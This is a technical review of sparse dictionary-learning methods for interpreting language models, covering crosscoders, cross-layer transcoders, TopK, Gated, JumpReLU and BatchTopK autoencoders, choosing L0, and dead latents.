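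Ablation measures a latent's effect directly. Templeton and colleagues set one latent to zero at one token, reran the rest of the model and recorded how the logit difference changed. This takes a separate run for every latent at every token where it is active, whereas a single gradient calculation gives attributions for all of them. They therefore often used attribution to choose which latents to ablate.

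Attribution treats the rest of the model as linear, so it can overestimate or underestimate a latent's effect. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activities of two latents. If $a=2$ and $b=0$, the output is 1 and its gradient with respect to $a$ is 1, so the first latent's attribution is 2. But removing that latent lowers the output by only 1.

Suppose a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two latents. When $a=2$ and $b=1$, the output and its gradient are both 0. Gradient-based attribution therefore assigns no importance to the latent with activation $a$, although removing it would raise the output to 1.

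Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent in their Sonnet case studies and found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects. For "Sacramento", the five latents with the largest ablation effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five have the largest attributions, in a slightly different order.

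Activation strength would have been a poor guide to which latents had the largest effects. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions.

To test whether these latents mattered only because the prompt was about Bryant, the researchers asked about his team's biggest rival, where the expected answer was "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalry and competition, while those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect.

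Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, the methods sometimes highlighted general latents for trivia questions or places. These latents may make the model more likely to continue with a city name. Comparing two capitals largely hides that effect, since both are cities.

### Features spread over several layers

Unlike a one-layer model, a deep model can also spread a feature across layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring MLP layers can each compute part of the same feature, and the parts add up in the stream. Training puts little pressure on the model to keep a feature in one layer, especially if the model has more layers than the computation has steps.

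An SAE on one of these MLP layers would receive only part of the feature. An SAE on the residual stream after both layers would receive the sum, which is why Templeton and colleagues preferred the residual stream. But the residual stream contains only the output of earlier layers. If layer 20 computes half of a feature and layer 21 the other half, an SAE placed between them receives only the first half. Moving the SAE later captures this feature but may split another one in the same way.

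Training a separate SAE at every layer produces duplicate latents, because a feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would need $5+5+3=13$ latents for these three features, and most of the connections between latents would only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next.

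### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE decomposes an activation at one point but does not describe how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar sparse network that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it approximates the layer's computation. Each latent represents an input that the layer responds to and what the layer adds in response. The encoder weights of a latent in a later layer then determine how strongly an earlier latent's output affects it, with no MLP nonlinearity in between.

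A crosscoder addresses duplication by using one set of latents for several layers. If $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ is the activation at layer $l$, the crosscoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^{l}\,\mathbf{x}^{l}+\mathbf{b}_e\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{l}=W_d^{l}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d^{l}$$

Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for each layer, so a single latent can represent a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer.

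Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the residual-stream layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means much of what the layers contain is redundant. But each crosscoder latent needs weights for every layer, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder was about half as compute-efficient as the SAEs. It was clearly better at describing the whole model at once, since it needed far fewer active latents for a given error.

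Most crosscoder latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Cross-layer superposition predicts this pattern, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it could also arise if one layer produces a feature and the next amplifies it. Their evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations, and they present the whole study as preliminary.

The decoder directions were more stable from layer to layer than chance would explain, but they still drifted substantially, even where the latent remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible reason when they trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP layer and on that layer's output. Many latents appeared in both, often with quite different directions. MLP layers seem to pass many features on with the same meaning but in a different direction, so researchers cannot assume that a feature's direction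 at one layer is the same ten layers later.

Crosscoders can also compare things other than layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features across snapshots of a model taken during training.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoder combines both ideas. Each latent receives its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of the MLP in that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the latents' activities and the predicted MLP output as

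$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_e^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_d^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that sets every value below a threshold to zero.

| Tool | Input | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | Input of one MLP layer | Output of that layer |
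| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The same activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Residual stream, at each latent's own layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph showing how strongly the active latents affect one another and the output.

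These graphs are simpler than those from separate transcoders. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders give a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with latents in layer 1. On one such prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

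Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. According to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, though it has ordinary transcoders for every layer of all five sizes. Other groups have also taken up the method. Lin (2025), in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, announced open-source cross-layer transcoders and a joint post on circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations.

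### How faithful the replacement is

A cross-layer transcoder can replace all of a model's MLP layers. In a demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with this replacement and checked whether it still chose the same next token. With the largest transcoder, it did so in 50% of cases. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

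In that model, the reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active latents per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 active latents per token, even though the dictionary was three times as large.

Errors accumulate when the replacement runs on its own, so the researchers correct for them before drawing a graph. For each prompt, they add the missing part of every MLP output and keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model, so the match is not evidence that both reach the output in the same way.

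To test whether a dictionary reproduces a model's mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and a replacement built from the dictionary, then compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but in this test they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes and clearly worse at predicting their size. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary reproduces the model's mechanism.

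The simplification itself can cause errors. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model works this way, the shorter cross-layer graph omits this interaction. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, found a similar problem in a small logical network whose true mechanism was known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same result. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, presumably because one latent that writes to several layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of active latents.

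Attention is a larger gap, because the graphs keep attention patterns fixed and so show what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the important step, in which the model locates the previous "Aunt" and the word that followed it. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in two-layer models using earlier methods.

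### Connections that hold for every prompt

Each attribution graph covers only one prompt, whereas the logit weights of the one-layer model applied to any text. Cross-layer transcoders partly restore this generality, because the direct connection between an earlier latent $s$ and a later latent $t$ does not depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this connection a virtual weight. It is the dot product of $t$'s encoder direction with the sum of $s$'s decoder directions at the layers in between.

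Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two that never fire together can still have a large weight between them, which has no effect in practice. The researchers reduced this problem by multiplying each weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents fire together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

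Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the latents' activities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. For a latent that promotes the names of games, this removed many connections to unrelated concepts. But it misses cases where one latent keeps another off, because the two then rarely fire together.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. The researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For $36+59$, one path combines the final digits 6 and 9 to give a final digit of 5, others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95.

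The researchers tested this by reversing the activity of the latents for the final digit 6. Haiku then answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 but kept the original tens digit. But reversing the latents for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

The arithmetic example also showed how easily people mislabel latents. Looking only at ordinary texts, the researchers thought the latent for 6 plus 9 was for sums ending in 5. They were able to correct the mistake by checking the latent on every possible sum, which can't be done for a concept such as a harmful request.

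## Replacing the L1 penalty: TopK, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

The JumpReLU function in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders is part of a wider change in how researchers train dictionaries. The one-layer study and the Claude 3 Sonnet study both enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in whole steps and gives no useful gradient for training, so they used the L1 penalty as a substitute. Its drawback is that it also penalizes how strongly each latent activates. Between April and December 2024, researchers published four alternatives.

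### How the L1 penalty shrinks activities

Suppose an activation contains a single feature with strength $a$, and one latent has exactly the right decoder direction, with length 1. If the latent's activity is $f$, the loss is

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

Its derivative, $-2(a-f)+\lambda$, is zero at

$$f=a-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $a=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the best activity is therefore 0.5, an example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). The SAE could reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss would then be 1 instead of 0.75. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. It also occurs in the earlier example with three latents and $\lambda=0.2$, where lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.9 raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.02 but reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.40.

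When the active latents' directions are orthogonal, the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from each activation, so weak activations lose the largest fraction of their value. With $\lambda=1$, an activation of 10 becomes 9.5, while one of 0.4 becomes zero.

ReLU makes the problem worse. Because features interfere, the encoder often computes a small positive value for a latent whose feature is absent, and ReLU lets this value through. Lowering the encoder offset would remove these false positives but also reduce the latent's activity when its feature is present.

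Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their Sonnet dictionaries, regardless of the number of features learned or the compute used. Anthropic had already tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off, so a very active latent is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one. This improved proxy metrics such as the error at a given L0, but it made the latents less interpretable, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

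### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the observation that an encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how active they are. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty, so a Gated SAE does the two jobs separately:

$$\mathbf{f}=H\big(W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}\big)\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

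The step function $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results latent by latent. For each latent, the gate and the magnitude estimate share an encoder direction but have separate scales and offsets, which adds few parameters.

The step function blocks the gradient, so the L1 penalty applies to the positive values that enter the gate. An extra loss term requires these values to reconstruct the input well by themselves, using a frozen copy of the decoder. This raises the compute per training step by 50%. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents.

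They tested Gated and ordinary SAEs on the one-layer model GELU-1L, Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B. At the same L0, Gated reconstructions preserved more of the language model's performance. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for the same result. In GELU-1L and Pythia, Gated reconstructions barely shrank, while those of ordinary SAEs shrank more as the penalty increased.

But shrinkage explains only a small part of the difference. The researchers took ordinary SAEs trained on GELU-1L, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's activation. This corrected the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAEs. Training with the L1 penalty therefore seems to produce worse directions too, which rescaling cannot fix. The researchers acknowledge that removing weak activations from ordinary SAEs might close part of the remaining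 gap.

### TopK autoencoders

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. They used the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey had introduced in 2013, and which fixes the number of active latents directly:

1. The encoder computes a value for every latent, $W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)$.
2. The TopK function keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the remaining $k$ latents.
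4. Training minimises the squared error, $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, with no sparsity penalty.

In the three-latent example, the encoder values are 2, −0.91 and −1.09, so TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the 2. Without an L1 penalty, lowering it to 1.9 would only increase the loss. OpenAI added an auxiliary loss to stop latents from going permanently inactive.

With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated. At an L0 of 128, adding latents also reduced the error faster for TopK than for ReLU.

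Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by holding an SAE's decoder and set of active latents fixed, then adjusting only the activations to minimise the reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs, the activations rose on average, as expected if training had pushed them too low. In TopK SAEs, the adjustments were smaller and had no consistent direction. The procedure closed only part of the gap between the two methods, which agrees with the result from GELU-1L.

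TopK forces every token to use exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much information the activation contains. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average number per token.

A TopK SAE also overfits to its value of $k$. When the researchers allowed more active latents after training than during it, the error improved slightly at first and then became much worse. This is presumably because latents outside the top $k$ have no effect on the reconstruction during training, so their values can be meaningless. Multi-TopK reduces the problem by adding a second reconstruction to the loss:

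$$\mathcal{L}(k)+\tfrac18\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

For $k=32$, the SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from its 32 strongest latents and also, with less weight in the loss, from its 128 strongest. This was enough to make the reconstruction improve steadily as more latents were allowed, although the error at $k$ latents was slightly higher than with plain TopK.

### A shared budget for many tokens

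BatchTopK removes the requirement that every token use the same number of latents. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda process a batch of $n$ tokens together and keep the $n\times k$ largest values in the whole batch. Take two tokens and $k=2$, with these encoder values:

| | Encoder values | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
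| Token 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |

TopK and BatchTopK both keep four values, but BatchTopK keeps the four largest in the whole batch. In the mathematical account given by *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK in effect sets a separate sparsity penalty for each token, while BatchTopK sets a single penalty for the whole batch.

After training, a token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace BatchTopK's selection with a fixed threshold. This threshold is the smallest value BatchTopK kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

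They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. With 32 active latents on average, it had a lower error than TopK and did less harm to the language model's predictions. The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the start-of-text marker, whose activation contains little information. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that a fixed number of latents per token is too rigid, but they did not test whether the latents were as interpretable as those from TopK.

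### JumpReLU and the straight-through gradient

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each latent a threshold $\theta$ that the SAE learns. If $z$ is the encoder's value for the latent, its activity is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A Gated SAE with shared encoder directions is mathematically equivalent to this, but JumpReLU SAEs train on a simpler loss that counts active latents directly:

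$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

Here $\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$ is the number of active latents. With one latent and a feature of strength $a$, switching the latent on adds $\lambda$ to the loss, while leaving it off adds $a^2$ in reconstruction error. The best threshold is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A feature above it keeps its full strength, whereas the L1 penalty would subtract $\lambda/2$ from it.

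The difficulty is learning the threshold. For a given token, a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never switches the latent on or off, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a higher threshold switches the latent off in a few more cases. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta}=\big(\mathbb{E}[I\mid z=\theta]-\lambda\big)\,p(\theta)$$

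$I$ is the increase in squared error from switching the latent off when its value is right at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty this removes. $p(\theta)$ is the density of encoder values at the threshold, so the gradient is larger when many tokens have values close to it. If the typical increase in error is less than $\lambda$, training raises the threshold.

To estimate this gradient from a batch, the researchers use a straight-through estimator, which replaces a derivative that is zero almost everywhere with an artificial one. For the step function that counts an active latent, the artificial derivative is

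$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}H(z-\theta)\;\to\;-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$K$ is 1 when its input is between −½ and ½, and 0 elsewhere, so only tokens within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold contribute. A similar formula gives the effect on the reconstruction. If the window is too narrow, it contains too few tokens and the estimate is noisy, but a wider window can include tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. The researchers used $\varepsilon=0.001$, after rescaling the activations to a standard size.

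Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three depths, for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. At a given L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than Gated and at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. It also takes less compute per training step, since TopK has to find the largest values and Gated needs an extra reconstruction. They call JumpReLU "a mild improvement".

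The ranking of the new methods is uncertain, because each group found its own method best on at least some measures. Gao and colleagues found that TopK performed best overall, the JumpReLU study favoured JumpReLU, and Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it did less harm to the model's predictions only at the lowest L0 tested. The advantage over the L1 penalty is more secure, because another laboratory reproduced it. In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well and that both clearly outperformed its L1 SAEs, despite much less tuning.

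### Whether the latents are still interpretable

After its experience with the tanh penalty, Anthropic tested whether the lower error came with less interpretable latents. Its researchers rated 100 latents without knowing which method had produced them, scoring how consistent each latent's pattern was and how complex a concept it represented. They found no discernible difference between the methods. They left out texts that activated a latent only weakly, because these would have revealed the method, so the result applies only to stronger activations.

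Other ratings gave similar results. In the Gated study, people judged 342 latents from Pythia and Gemma 7B, and Gated latents scored slightly higher, but this could have been due to chance. In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents and found JumpReLU, Gated and TopK about equally interpretable. Better reconstruction has therefore not made the typical latent noticeably easier to understand.

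The new methods do produce more latents that fire often. Anthropic's comparison counted them:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, $k=20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, $k=50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

With $k=100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that latents this frequent tended to be harder to interpret in JumpReLU dictionaries, but such latents made up less than 0.06% of the total.

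Anthropic responded by aiming for a lower L0, which the new methods allow without increasing the error. At low L0, the frequent latents did not seem to be a problem. Because the tanh penalty had also produced frequent latents, the researchers concluded that the penalty might have been less harmful than they first thought, at least in large dictionaries with few active latents.

### What scale changed

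The L1 penalty remained usable on large models. Templeton and colleagues used it to train a dictionary of 34 million latents and found many interpretable ones. The shrinkage it causes, $\lambda/2$, does not depend on the size of the model or the dictionary, so small models have the same problem. Gated autoencoders improved results in GELU-1L, which their developers chose as the closest comparison to the one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues. That study would probably have benefited from a better sparsity method too.

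Scale did make the change more valuable. OpenAI's results show the benefit of TopK growing with the dictionary. Large dictionaries are also expensive to train, and with an L1 penalty researchers may have to train several to find the $\lambda$ that gives the L0 they want. TopK and BatchTopK let them choose L0 in advance. JumpReLU can do nearly the same if the penalty measures the distance from a target:

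$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{f}\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2$$

Since 2024, the large laboratories have mostly moved to SAEs that use thresholds. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 also uses it, together with a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. In 2025, Anthropic published a procedure for training JumpReLU SAEs. It is still trying new kinds of SAE, including the turn-averaged SAE in its *Circuits Updates* (2026).

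BatchTopK remains common in research. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the shared budget across the layers of a transcoder. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are similar at inference, because after training a BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

JumpReLU may help transcoders less than it helps SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why their transcoders for an earlier Gemma model harmed its predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did.

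### Choosing the number of active latents

All these methods still require a researcher to choose L0, directly or through a penalty. Most studies treat this choice as a trade-off: a lower L0 gives a simpler description but a higher error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with any other value learns the wrong latents.

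To see why, suppose feature A is present with strength 1, and feature B is also present with strength 1 half the time. Their directions are at right angles, and the SAE can use only one latent. If the latent points correctly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is present, an average of 0.5. If it points between them, with components of 0.85 along A and 0.53 along B, the average error falls to 0.19. Training will therefore push the latent toward this mixture.

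Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in toy models with known features. One had five features, of which two were active on average. They started a BatchTopK SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. The latents for four of the features each acquired a component of the fifth, which was positive when those features tended to occur with the fifth and negative when they tended to occur without it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly acquire a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

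A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 nevertheless had a lower error (2.73) than one built from the true features (4.88). The researchers also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it regardless of initialization.

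Raising L0 later did not fully correct the errors caused by starting too low. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11 still had many incorrect latents, while one that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. It is therefore safer to start with L0 too high than too low.

This weakens the usual way of comparing methods, which is to plot error against L0. Below the correct L0, a dictionary that mixes features would have lower error than the true dictionary at the same L0. Gao and colleagues had noted a more extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with $k=1$ could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly while revealing no structure. Some of the advantage measured in the 2024 studies could come from more effective mixing, which may be why the better reconstructions did not bring clearly more interpretable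 latents.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the similarity between latents' decoder directions, which is higher when latents share components of the same features. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen by their method was also where SAEs performed best on tests that use a few latents to classify text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

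That conclusion depends on how well the toy models represent real ones. In the main experiments, the features are all at right angles and the SAE has exactly one latent for each. A language model probably has many more features than any dictionary has latents. Evidence from Gemma 2 2B suggests that the problem is real, but it comes from only one small model.

It also conflicts with Anthropic's advice to aim for a low L0, although both could be right, since latents that fire too often and latents that mix features are different faults. Gao and colleagues found that as $k$ rose in GPT-2 Small, single latents became better at predicting known properties of a text, such as its language, and then became worse. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries with target L0s of about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, and users can choose among them. If each site in the model has one correct L0, at most one of the three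 can match it.

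## Latents that never fire

A latent helps to describe the model only if it fires on some text, and in large dictionaries many latents never fire. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it stays inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste computing power and reduce the number of latents available to describe the model.

### How a latent dies

Training adjusts a latent only through the tokens on which it fires. If the encoder's value for the latent is negative, ReLU outputs zero, and a slight change to the encoder weights would still give zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero. The decoder direction gets no gradient either, because the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction.

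An L1 penalty can make a latent stop firing. It shrinks activities by $\lambda/2$, so a latent whose activity would stay below that level without the penalty never fires. Decoder directions start out random, so a latent may stop firing before its direction becomes useful. In February 2024, Anthropic called this problem "a constant struggle" in training SAEs.

TopK has no penalty, but a latent still dies if its value is never among the $k$ largest. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that dead latents can recover, but only when other weights change. In a TopK SAE, the strongest latents may weaken, which lets others enter the top $k$. A latent whose encoder value is always negative can recover only if $\mathbf{b}_d$, the offset that the encoder subtracts from every activation, changes.

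Latents fire less often in wider and sparser dictionaries. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average, so over 10 million tokens the average latent fires at most about 2,900 times in the 1M dictionary and about 90 times in the 34M dictionary. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that rarely used latents then get fewer updates, become less useful and fire even less. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on a weather model and found that dead latents took much longer to revive when $k$ was low, especially in large dictionaries.

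### Resampling in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resetting them during training, which they called resampling. They did this four times in the first 100,000 of 1 million training steps:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Calculate the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activations.
3. For each dead latent, pick one of these activations, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be picked.
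4. Point the latent's decoder and encoder directions at the chosen activation. Make the encoder weights only a fifth as long as those of the average live latent, so that the latent fires weakly at first.

Resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents that people could probably interpret. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if resampling was too frequent. Dead latents were more common with a high learning rate, small batches or repeated data.

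Besides the dead latents, many others fired on only about 1 in 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues called these the ultralow density cluster. Almost none of them were interpretable, whereas almost all of the more frequent ones were. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the study on a similar model, found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. These rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together.

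Anthropic's February 2024 update proposed that the rare latents had never found a useful decoder direction, so training pushed their activity down whenever they fired. It did this partly by adjusting their encoder weights on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text, where a suitable weight acts like a negative offset. This gave the rare latents similar encoder directions. On this account, they were failing for the same reason as the dead latents.

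### Ghost grads

In January 2024, Anthropic announced a replacement for resampling called ghost grads, which gives dead latents an artificial gradient:

1. Run the SAE as usual and calculate the reconstruction error.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, here defined as those silent for 2 million tokens, and replace ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error.
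4. Add a loss term for the difference between this output and the error, rescaled to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss.

An exponential is always positive and always rising, so even a latent with a very negative encoder value gets a gradient. The method left few dead latents, and often none. It roughly doubled the compute needed, but Anthropic thought this was often worthwhile because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

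Ghost grads had greatly improved SAEs on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and found that fixing it made the loss worse. In Anthropic's March update, after other changes and bug fixes, ghost grads no longer gave a meaningful improvement.

By April, Anthropic had dropped ghost grads and resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Its new recipe started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions initially matched. The L1 penalty began at zero and rose to full strength over the first 5% of training, which gave latents some time to become useful. Anthropic reported no problems with dictionaries of up to several million latents.

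### Dead latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues cite this recipe as the fuller description of their method. Its low rate of dead latents held for the smallest Sonnet dictionary but not much beyond:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Approximate number alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The 34M dictionary had eight times as many latents as the 4M dictionary, but only about four times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

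One likely cause is the length of training. The largest dictionary was trained for the number of steps that should give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. In the scaling experiments, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps as compute increased, so a larger dictionary had less training data per latent. This lowers the loss efficiently, but it gives each latent fewer chances to become useful.

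The Sonnet encoder also had no shared offset to subtract from its input, so a latent whose encoder value was negative on all the training data could not recover.

### OpenAI's two fixes

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI faced the same problem, with up to 90% of latents dying without countermeasures. They measured this on GPT-2 Small, not GPT-4, using a dictionary of 2 million latents with $k=32$. The dead latents made the reconstruction substantially worse.

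Their first fix was the transposed initialisation that Anthropic had adopted at about the same time. Each latent's encoder weights start parallel to its decoder direction, although training can later move them apart. This probably helps because the latent then fires on activations that its decoder direction can help reconstruct. If the two directions were unrelated, the latent would often fire where it only added to the reconstruction error.

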